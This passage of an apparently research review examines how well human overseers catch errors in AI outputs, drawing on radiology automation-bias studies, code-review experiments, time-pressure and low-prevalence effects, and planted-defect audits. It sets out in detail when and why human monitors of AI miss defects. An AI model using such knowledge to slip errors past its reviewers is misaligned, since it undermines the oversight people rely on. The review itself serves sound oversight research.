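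Kim, Schramm and colleagues later ran a smaller study with real software, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

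| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Harmless brain spots rated certainly clear, without AI | The same spots, with the false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

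In the mammogram study, experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, though even they were wrong more than half the time. A hospital that compared its radiologists only on cases with correct suggestions would therefore see almost no benefit from experience.

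The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this the clearest experimental estimate of people's tendency to follow automated advice, but notes that the AI was simulated, though the radiologists believed it was a new product. The figures compare results with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how each group would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, the three groups were about equally likely to rate the harmless spots as certainly clear when they worked without AI. When the software falsely flagged these spots, the inexperienced radiologists changed their ratings, while the very experienced ones kept theirs. The inexperienced radiologists also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots with AI, compared with nine without it. So in this study, experience mainly helped radiologists keep to a correct judgement when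 the software contradicted it. However, each group had only three people, so one unusually stubborn or compliant radiologist could have changed the result considerably.

A radiologist can check a spot that AI software has wrongly marked, but she has to find a tumour it has missed without that help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on ten mammogram readers in a study led by the University of Nottingham. On a set of cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read the same cases with the AI's marks. On normal cases where the AI had marked harmless spots, they did better with it than without it. They all read the cases alone first and with AI six weeks later, so the order may have affected the results. The report does not compare readers by experience, but the drop shows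 that professional mammogram readers can still be misled by an omission.

### Does experience with AI tools help?

Warning people about AI's weaknesses might give them some of the benefit of experience with it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which 92 radiologists in total judged 15 mammography examinations, with a separate AI suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong.

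To test the effect of warnings, one of the experiments randomly assigned radiologists to watch a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, or to watch no video, before judging the mammograms. The videos did little to stop them from following wrong suggestions. But the warnings were about AI in general. Through experience with a particular system, radiologists might learn something much more specific, such as that it often overlooks a certain kind of tumour.

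Comfort with technology might make people less willing to overrule an AI system. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either an 8 or a 2, so the score was always too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the score came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked them what score the work deserved.

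A list beside the work showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers hardly needed to know the subject. The experiment mostly measured whether they would overrule a score they could see was wrong.

When the score was too harsh and was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own scores were on average 1.38 points away from the fair one. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, this gap was 0.30 points (22%) larger when the harsh score was attributed to AI (95% interval: 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the score was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference, but the interval ran from 0.63 points smaller to 0.41 points larger, so an effect of the same size remains possible. In a combined analysis, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores.

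The effect on harsh scores was clear among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49 points) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44 points). It was small and not statistically significant among teachers with lower technological literacy or only a bachelor's degree. Years of teaching made no significant difference. These results only weakly suggest that familiarity does not protect people, because some of the subgroups' intervals overlap and confidence with technology is different from experience with AI graders.

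There is reason to doubt Goulas and colleagues' suggestion that teachers left harsh AI scores in place because they saw the AI as competent. The teachers answered the questions about competence after giving their scores, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, even when its score was harsh.

The experiment is large and randomised, and it isolates the effect of the label well. It provides much less evidence about how expertise affects detection, because all the participants were teachers and each judged only one piece of work. Comparing them with people who don't teach could show whether professional knowledge makes people more willing to overrule the AI.

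### How far expertise raises the catch rate

The largest measured advantage of expertise is the 26-point difference between the most and least experienced radiologists in the mammogram study when the AI was wrong. The brain-scan study supports an advantage for false findings, but it had only three people at each level of experience. For errors in the wording of a report, the advantage was about nine points and came mostly from one person. There is no good estimate for defects that can be found only by comparing a claim with its evidence, because even the experts missed most of the examples that researchers have planted.

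It would be risky to turn any of these differences into a rule about whom to hire. The comparisons by experience use few people per group, few defective outputs, or both. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that experts and novices judge the same defective outputs, with J people in each group and N outputs. Using the invented variances from the catch-rate example in the previous section, the variance of the difference between the groups' catch rates is

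2 × [0.025/J + 0.15/(J × N)]

The differences between outputs cancel because both groups judge the same ones. The formula gives these margins of error at the 95% level:

| People in each group | Defective outputs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | ±31 points |
| 10 | 4 | ±22 points |
| 20 | 50 | ±10 points |
| 100 | 50 | ±5 points |

If the physicians who reviewed the AI drafts had been ten veterans and ten newcomers, the study would have been similar to the second row, and even a 20-point advantage for the veterans could easily have been chance. The true margins are probably wider, because the formula treats expertise as equally helpful for every defect, and a doctor's training is likely to help more with a missed blood clot than with a typo.

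A larger study could also separate the kinds of expertise better than existing studies do. Researchers cannot randomly assign medical knowledge, so they would have to recruit people with and without it and accept that the two groups differ in other ways. But within each group, they can randomly choose who learns a checking routine and who is briefed on a particular AI system's typical mistakes. The results would show whether trained checkers without medical knowledge can match untrained physicians, and on which defects.

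## How time and attention affect detection

Two overseers with the same knowledge can get different results if one looks for longer or in a better place. *Looks Fine to Me* offers evidence on this because the researchers logged the tests, edits and messages of 36 people as they worked with a coding agent.

Each participant did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that failed visibly. Participants could hand in a program only after it passed an automatic check. The silently defective programs passed this check, while the visibly broken ones failed it, with a comment that explained the problem. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could also read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

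They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), but the rate varied enormously between tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average minutes on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member bills | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 6.1 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 |
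| Equipment log | Keeps a machine's first listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 |
| Attendance | Drops members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 7.3 |
| Timetable | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 8.7 |

One well-chosen test would have exposed any one of these defects. For the bills, the test is a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave nothing to pay. For the timetable, it is two classes where the second starts exactly when the first ends.

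The six beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These rates count only defects that participants repaired. In four further cases, participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it, so counting all noticed defects would raise the overall rate from 39% to about 45%.

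A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visibly broken program, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and one more repair would have doubled it. The published totals are also inconsistent, because the 40% rate given for all 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure implies 14 repairs, while 12 and 1 make 13. The rate was 39% when the silent defect came before the visible failure, so there was no lasting benefit overall.

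The improvement between rounds is better supported. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three programs had done, and the resolution rate rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but they aimed them better in the second and recognised the defect in 54% of cases instead of 31%. Everyone had both feedback and practice, so either may have caused the improvement.

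### Why time on task is misleading

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This difference doesn't show that more time would have helped them spot the rest, because the times include repairs. Someone who spots a defect after five minutes and spends five more fixing it takes ten minutes in total. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the highest success rates. People spent longer on the timetable, where one in 12 succeeded, than on the bills, where nine in 12 did.

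In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge, but not repair, AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a program's result meets a requirement. The programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d' of only about 0.6. They took an average of 123 seconds when they rejected a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. On correct assertions, they took about the same time whether they were right or not.

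So a gap remains without any repairs, though it shrinks from 86% more time to 27%. Even this may partly be a result of detection, because confirming a suspicion takes time. When ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, they often worked through a counterexample before calling one wrong, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had.

People can also spend extra time on things that don't improve their accuracy. The programmers took about 20 seconds longer on assertions that came with an accurate explanation in plain English than on assertions without one, but their judgments were not significantly more accurate.

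*Computed tomographic colonography* avoids part of the problem by timing radiologists only on the scans they called normal, where they had no polyp to confirm or describe. Radiologists who took 16% longer over these scans had a detection rate about 1% higher. This difference is small, and slower radiologists may also be more careful in other ways. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether content was true were 74% accurate when they took more than 34 seconds and 67% accurate when they were quicker. Here too, the extra time may not explain the difference, because people chose their own pace and may have answered slowly for reasons that also affected their accuracy.

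### Assigning the time at random

To settle the question, researchers would have to set the review time themselves. They could give overseers sound and defective programs and randomly allow 2, 5, 10 or 20 minutes for each review. When the time runs out, the overseer approves or rejects the program, and any repair comes afterwards. Each program should be reviewed under every time limit, but by different overseers, so that nobody sees it twice. The researchers would then plot the catch rate and the false-alarm rate against the minutes allowed, because hurried people may also become more or less willing to reject a program. They should group the results by the time allowed rather than the time used, because overseers choose whether to stop early.

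The shape of the curve matters as much as its slope. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time to find a defect. If κ is 5 minutes, an overseer finds 63% of defects in 5 minutes and 86% in 10. Under this formula, anyone who looks for long enough will find every defect. That seems doubtful for the timetable defect, because a person who never thinks of back-to-back classes could read the code all afternoon without finding it.

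A ceiling can represent such people. In this invented example, everyone would eventually find the first defect, with κ at 20 minutes. Only 40% of people could ever find the second, but they find it quickly, with κ at 3 minutes:

| Minutes allowed | Slow to find | Found quickly or never |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 32% |
| 10 | 39% | 39% |
| 30 | 78% | 40% |
| 60 | 95% | 40% |

People miss some defects because they run out of time, and miss others that more time would barely help them find. A study that allows ten minutes for everything can't distinguish the two. Some experiments have already used a single limit. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), for example, gave people 45 seconds for each of nearly 16,000 judgements of AI-written maths solutions. Varying the limit would have shown how detection changes with time.

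No known study has measured such a curve for AI-written programs or reports. The closest experiment used images. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), visitors to a public website judged whether images were real photographs or made by 2024 image generators. After a visitor's first five images, the website showed each new image for a randomly chosen time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or with no time limit.

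| Viewing time | AI-generated images recognised |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 82% |
| No limit | 82% |

Accuracy on real photographs rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds of viewing and then levelled off, so people got better at telling real photographs from AI-generated images and did not just become more suspicious. Their sensitivity (d') rose from about 1.2 at one second to about 1.7 at twenty. Because the website assigned the viewing times, this is good evidence that looking for longer improves detection.

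Extra time helped most with what the researchers call functional flaws, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Accuracy on images with these flaws improved by 18% from one second to unlimited time, compared with 11% for odd anatomy or an artificial style. Functional flaws are often away from the main subject, so people have to look for them. They are probably the closest match for subtle defects in a program, though people need minutes to read a program and can't take in most of it at a glance.

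*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested how time pressure affects people receiving AI advice. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a list of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The main experiment had 316 participants. The researchers randomly gave some of them two on-screen timers, one for the whole 20-minute session and one that suggested a minute per puzzle.

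Among people who saw the advice before answering, the timers cut the average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds. The share of wrong or second-best recommendations they followed rose from 41% to 59%. Their overall accuracy score fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74, because following the AI was usually a good idea. Tracking only speed and accuracy would therefore have missed the increase in poor recommendations followed.

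People who had to answer before seeing the advice followed 44% of the poor recommendations under time pressure and 36% without time pressure. Answering first may have protected them from poor advice, but it also increased the time per puzzle from 41 to 55 seconds.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same team switched the timers on and off every five minutes and found no significant effect on how often people followed poor advice. People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was switched off. Researchers who want to plot catch rate against time limit may therefore need to give each overseer a single time limit, even though this requires more overseers.

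Time pressure can also make errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Half of the estimates in each session had a time limit. After bad AI advice, the experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%, and the time limit did not increase this rate. But the time limit did make them rely more on the AI, and the wrong estimates were further from the truth.

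### How much checking is worth the time

More time improves detection in at least some tasks, but past some point, checking takes more time than it saves. Lijo uses the search formula to work out when to stop. Suppose that κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a missed defect takes 600 minutes to deal with later. If 10% of outputs are defective, the total expected time is lowest when reviewers check each one for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the defects. If only 2% are defective, it is lowest at about 4 minutes, which catches 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of all outputs are released with a defect.

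A falling catch rate is therefore not always a sign of carelessness. An overseer who checks a better AI system less thoroughly may be using her time sensibly, provided she knows how often it fails. If she thinks 1% of outputs are defective when 10% are, she will check for less than a minute and catch about 15% of the defects.

Lijo tested this kind of misplaced trust on a language model rather than people. The model reviewed briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When Lijo understated the drafts' error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief than when given the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it missed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. People may react less sharply, because the model tended to check either everything or nothing, whereas the theory predicts a gradual change.

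Programmers seem to be giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects on GitHub, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted changes had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate. For changes with no sign of AI use, the rate had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level. Reviewers would also comment less if the code were cleaner, so we can't tell from these figures how many defects they now miss.

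### Three ways to miss a defect

Radiology researchers can study attention more directly by recording where a reader looks. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. In about 30% of the misses, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, which the researchers took to mean that it had not registered. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer but still did not report it, presumably after deciding that it was harmless.

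The same three things can go wrong with the refund program, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Kind of miss | In the refund example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Never looking at the place | The analyst never reads the line that drops orders | More time, or a tool that marks the lines and requirements nobody has checked |
| Looking without recognising | She reads the line but doesn't realise that lost parcels have no delivery date | Subject knowledge, or a test order without a date |
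| Recognising but dismissing | She sees that orders are missing but assumes another program handles them | A second reviewer, or a rule that someone must explain every missing record |

The 0.6-second boundary is crude. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off can put a miss in the wrong group. The proportions of each kind of miss also change with the task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, dismissals are the most common kind of miss on chest X-rays but made up a fairly small share in a study of chest CT scans. When radiologists watched a simulated flight through the colon, they almost always looked at the right place, and most misses were failures to recognise what they saw. Kundel and Nodine's percentages may therefore not hold for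 AI-written code.

*Looks Fine to Me* roughly classifies the 43 misses in code by what participants tested. In 34 of them, participants never produced any evidence that could have revealed the defect. Six times they relied on the automatic check alone, 23 times they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, and five times they tested for a different problem. In five more misses, they had the evidence on screen but did not understand it. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

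These groups do not exactly match the radiologists' groups. A participant who ran no useful test may still have read the faulty line, and failing at a repair is different from dismissing a defect. The participants wore gaze-tracking glasses, but the published analysis covers general patterns such as how often their eyes moved, not whether they looked at the faulty line.

Even so, the breakdown suggests that most of these participants needed a better idea of what to test. Rerunning the same example for longer would not have helped. One participant noticed that the supplied example contained no tags with mixed capitals, wrote a test that included some, and saw the program fail. A tool that lists untested requirements could prompt others to do the same.

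### Can confidence show which approvals need a second look?

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were usually confident when they missed a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). If a company had sent every approval rated 3 or lower to a second reviewer, it would have rechecked only nine of the misses. Average confidence was 4.1 on the timetable task, where almost everyone failed, and 4.5 on the bills. Seeing their first-round results did not make participants' confidence a better guide to their accuracy in the second round.

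Kaufman and Murali's 86 programmers were also about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, averaging about 4 out of 5. Explanations that omitted part of an assertion's behavior made people more confident than having no explanation, but not more accurate.

The pathology experiment suggests that AI advice can make confidence even less useful. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, but higher confidence while using the AI was associated with more reliance on it. A reviewer who feels sure because the AI agrees with her would not send the case for a second look.

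Ratings of suspicion about a particular output, like those in *EduPanel*, can still help separate defective outputs from sound ones. But people who don't know they overlooked something have no reason to lower their confidence in a finished piece of work.

Asking people how thoroughly they checked may work better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated their thoroughness an average of 4.1 out of 5 where they resolved the silent defect and 3.5 where they missed it. The rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people rate themselves highly however carefully they check. Like time on task, the rating is also affected by the outcome, since people who have just found and fixed a defect will feel that they were thorough.

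In radiology, how long a reader looks at a spot is a more promising signal. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that when radiologists looked at a nodule but missed it, their gaze rested on it for about three seconds on average. They usually moved on from harmless areas within one second. When researchers showed radiologists where they had lingered and let them read the image again, performance improved by 16%, though the method can't help with places they never looked at.

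In AI oversight, a trial of confidence, thoroughness or viewing time as a signal for choosing which approvals to recheck needs to compare it with random selection. A second reviewer who rechecks a random fifth of all approvals will, on average, see a fifth of the missed defects. A signal is worth using only if the fifth it selects contains clearly more of the missed defects than that.

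## Rare defects and the difference between a test and daily work

In most of the experiments described so far, a large share of the outputs were defective. In daily work, an overseer may see only one defective output in a hundred. Her catch rate from a test may not hold at work, because people tend to flag less when defects are rare. Even if her catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, a much larger share of her flags will be false alarms.

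### What a flag is worth

Suppose an overseer catches 44% of defects and flags 10% of sound outputs, like the experts in *EduPanel*, and reviews 1,000 outputs.

| | 200 defects | 10 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 88 | About 4 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Flags that are right | 88 of 168 (52%) | About 4 of 103 (4%) |
| Approved outputs that are defective | 112 of 832 (13%) | About 6 of 897 (0.6%) |

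The share of flags that are right is the *positive predictive value*. If p is the prevalence, H the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, it equals

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

When p is small, there are so many sound outputs that false alarms outnumber real catches. With ten defects, only 9% of her flags would be right even if she caught all ten. For half of her flags to be right at her present catch rate, her false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.44%.

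Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when the disease is rare enough. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Clinical Impact of 939 Chest Radiographs* repeats an example from the radiologist Harold Kundel, in which a test catches 95% of disease and raises false alarms on 1% of healthy people. If 5% of people have the disease, 83% of the test's alarms are correct, but if only 0.05% have it, 4.5% of the alarms are correct.

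With these numbers, the overseer could learn to stop flagging. Suppose a colleague investigates each flag and tells her the result. With ten defects per thousand outputs, about 23 of every 24 outputs she flags turn out to be fine. She hears nothing about the six defects she approved, because nobody investigates approved outputs. Almost all of her feedback therefore suggests that she flags too much. A manager who tracks accuracy would reach the same conclusion, because the overseer's accuracy would rise from about 90% to 99% if she approved everything unread.

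Kundel thought that radiologists might unconsciously adjust in this way, and so find less disease. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* proposes a more specific explanation, that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. For someone with the same d' as the *EduPanel* experts (1.13), the equal-variance model gives these rates:

| Share of outputs that are defective | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
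|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 20% | 49% | 13% |
| 1% | 11% | 0.9% |

When 1% of outputs are defective, she would miss about nine defects per thousand outputs and raise about nine false alarms. The two kinds of error feel balanced, but she has caught only one defect in nine. The explanation that people balance these errors assumes they have some idea of how many targets they miss. When the researchers gave people false feedback about their misses, detection rose. An overseer who hears only about her false alarms might raise her threshold for flagging defects even further.

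### Experiments with rare targets

In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched simulated baggage scans for a target and could look for as long as they liked. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists have since found this *prevalence effect*, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

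Some misses happen because people get used to pressing "absent" after a long run of empty images and press it too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews experiments in which letting people correct their last answer eliminated these misses. It didn't help on harder searches, so those misses must have another cause.

Most of the evidence points to the threshold. When targets are rare, people catch fewer targets and also raise fewer false alarms. They also stop searching sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer of the objects in each image.

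It is less clear whether discrimination also falls. Chen and Howe report that d' stayed about the same in a 2007 baggage experiment by Wolfe's team but changed with prevalence in later studies of professional baggage screeners and of cytologists, who look for cancer in cell samples. Kundel (2000), in *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, found that d' was higher at low prevalence (3.9) than at high prevalence (1.4) across 12 studies of lung cancer on chest X-rays. He didn't conclude that rarity improves discrimination, because a stricter threshold can raise the calculated d' when suspicion varies more across diseased cases than across healthy ones. The 12 studies also used different patients, so prevalence was not the only difference between them.

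Some research suggests that rarity can sometimes have the opposite effect. As examples of a category become rarer, people may widen the category and start to flag things they would once have passed. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) investigates the role of feedback in both effects. This matters for AI oversight because some overseers learn the result of every flag, while others never learn whether they were right.

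How often each kind of target appears also affects how often people find it. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in baggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players chose to play and the rarest items may have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, rarity could matter even when defects are common overall, because 5% of programs could be defective while any particular defect, such as dropping orders without a delivery date, appears in only one in several thousand.

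### The laboratory and the clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether the effect occurs in real medical work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each added mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, and none of them reported recognising a test case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

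| | In the clinic (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were clearly visible to people who expected cancer. The difference between the clinic and the laboratory was statistically significant for misses but not for false alarms. Taken at face value, the rates imply both a higher threshold and a lower d' in the clinic (about 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the laboratory).

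The radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study, and their decisions could not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. But they could not separate the effect of prevalence from the effects of other differences between the laboratory and the clinic. Everyone would have noticed if prevalence in the clinic had risen to 50%, and a laboratory session at 1% would have needed thousands of healthy mammograms. Tests of people who oversee AI would face the same problem. At 1% prevalence, a test with 50 defects would need 5,000 outputs, which would take more than 800 hours to review at ten minutes each.

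In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), by contrast, nine radiologists did better and differed less from one another when they first judged mammograms in the clinic than when they reread them in the laboratory. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that in two earlier studies where radiologists did better in the clinic, they had computer aids or extra images there that they lacked in the test.

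Soh and colleagues tried to give readers the same information in a test as in the clinic. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread about 200 examinations from their own past work. Their new ratings agreed with the old ones almost as well as two test readings of the same images agreed with each other (0.69 to 0.73, against 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was lowest when the readers could not see the patient's earlier mammograms, which they had been able to see in the clinic. A test of overseers should likewise provide the documents and tools they have at work.

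Overall accuracy was somewhat higher in the tests than in the clinic, possibly because the readers caught more cancers. This is weak evidence that tests overstate how well people do in daily work, because the researchers had filled each set with about equal numbers of cancers that the reader had missed and found in the clinic. That selection put the clinical catch rate for each set near 50%. A reader who normally catches 70% would probably do better on a second reading even under identical conditions.

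Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of expectations, and they have found little effect on discrimination. Evans and colleagues cite work by Gur's team in which prevalence did not change radiologists' AUC, although a later analysis of the same data found a shift in their confidence ratings. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays, half abnormal, and told them to expect different numbers of abnormalities. The AUC did not differ significantly, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology*.

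The radiologists did look longer at normal images when they expected more abnormal ones. Across two such studies, they spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected 9 abnormal images in 30, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22, according to *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*. The lowest expected rate was 30%, so these studies can't rule out a loss of accuracy at 1%.

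A test's catch rate can't safely be assumed to hold in daily work, even if AUC is the same in both, because the threshold for flagging a defect is what most often changes when defects become rare.

### Attention over a long session

Detection can also fall as a session goes on, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. In the classic experiments, people watch for brief signals that they can miss by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where the image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Similarly, a person watching an agent's actions scroll past can miss a defect through a few seconds' inattention, whereas a person reviewing a finished program can go back.

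Taylor-Phillips and Elze looked for a decline in radiologists' performance over a session in six published studies. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* reports that time per case fell by 9% to 23% over a session in the four studies that recorded it. In the three longest sessions, of 60 to 100 cases, readers either caught less disease or raised fewer false alarms towards the end. The shorter sessions, of 27 to 50 mammograms, did not show these declines, and in one of them the detection rate rose.

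Fewer false alarms could mean that readers had learned to recognise healthy cases, or that they had raised their thresholds after finding less disease than they expected. The later cases may also have differed from the earlier ones. Researchers who study overseers can rule out this last explanation by giving each person the outputs in a different random order, then comparing both rates early and late in the shift.

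*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) argues that people disengage more often when there is little to find, and miss targets while their minds are wandering. If so, telling an overseer to flag more readily would not help much, because she isn't paying attention. AISI is interested in ways to keep auditors attentive when defects are rare.

### Planting tests in live work

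Airports use software called *threat image projection*, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the weapon was artificial. This gives screeners more to find and lets managers measure the catch rate during ordinary work. Evans and colleagues suggest using their inserted mammograms in a similar way to audit radiologists.

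In a 2007 study, Wolfe's team tested a way to reduce misses on rare targets. People searched 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers interspersed ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target and people learned whether they were right. Misses on the rare targets fell to the level found when targets are common, but false alarms rose. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the other remedies the team tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs, did not work. According to Chen and Howe, the benefit of the blocks wears off within a few dozen images.

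Chen and Howe compared a more permanent version with double reading, in which two people check each image and a third resolves disagreements. In their version, only one person made the first check, and the time saved went to checking extra images that always contained a target, which raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. Participants, who were not radiologists, knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

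In the first experiment, people took an average of 23 seconds to declare an image empty, compared with 14 seconds under double reading. In the second, which used blobs that looked more like tumours, hits and false alarms both rose, and d' stayed about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but decided not to recommend one. The experiments had only 13 or 14 first-stage observers each, so they could have missed a modest improvement in d'.

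Copying this in AI review to keep prevalence high would take a lot of extra work. If 1% of outputs are defective, a company would have to add about 240 planted defects to every 1,000 real outputs to reach 20%, and 980 to reach 50%. It would also have to handle more false alarms. If the planted defects led the overseer from the first table to adopt a neutral threshold, with the same d', she would catch about three more of the ten defects in 1,000 real outputs and raise about 180 more false alarms. That might be worthwhile for code that controls a power station but not for a draft newsletter.

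Estimating an overseer's catch rate to within ten percentage points either way takes about 96 planted defects. If one is planted per hundred real outputs, she would have to review about 9,600 real outputs to see them all. Pooling results from several overseers would be faster but would give only a group average. Evans and colleagues could report only a group average because each radiologist saw about eight test cases.

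The choice of planted defects could distort the result. In one of the baggage experiments that Chen and Howe describe, frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a rare gun. Planted arithmetic slips may therefore not make an overseer any more likely to notice missing orders. They could also make the company overconfident, because the overseer may learn to recognise the style of the planted defects and score well on them while missing natural ones.

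Planting defects is also dangerous in practice, because the overseer may approve a program with a planted defect, and the company must then stop it from running. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, identity numbers and medical histories for their test cases, then block those cases from receiving an official report. An AI agent's output may trigger other work as soon as someone approves it, so the company would need to intercept the planted version and replace it with the sound one.

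### What a scientist caught during real experiments

Daily work also provides natural errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three recorded sessions, totalling more than 50 active hours, in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents at a US X-ray facility. A lead agent passed work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed data, chose the next measurement and reported results.

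An AI audit later searched the complete transcripts for corrections, meaning messages that showed an earlier claim or action was wrong. The audit made two independent passes through the messages. If only one pass found a correction, at least two of three further AI checks had to confirm it. The audit then traced who introduced each error and who first caught it.

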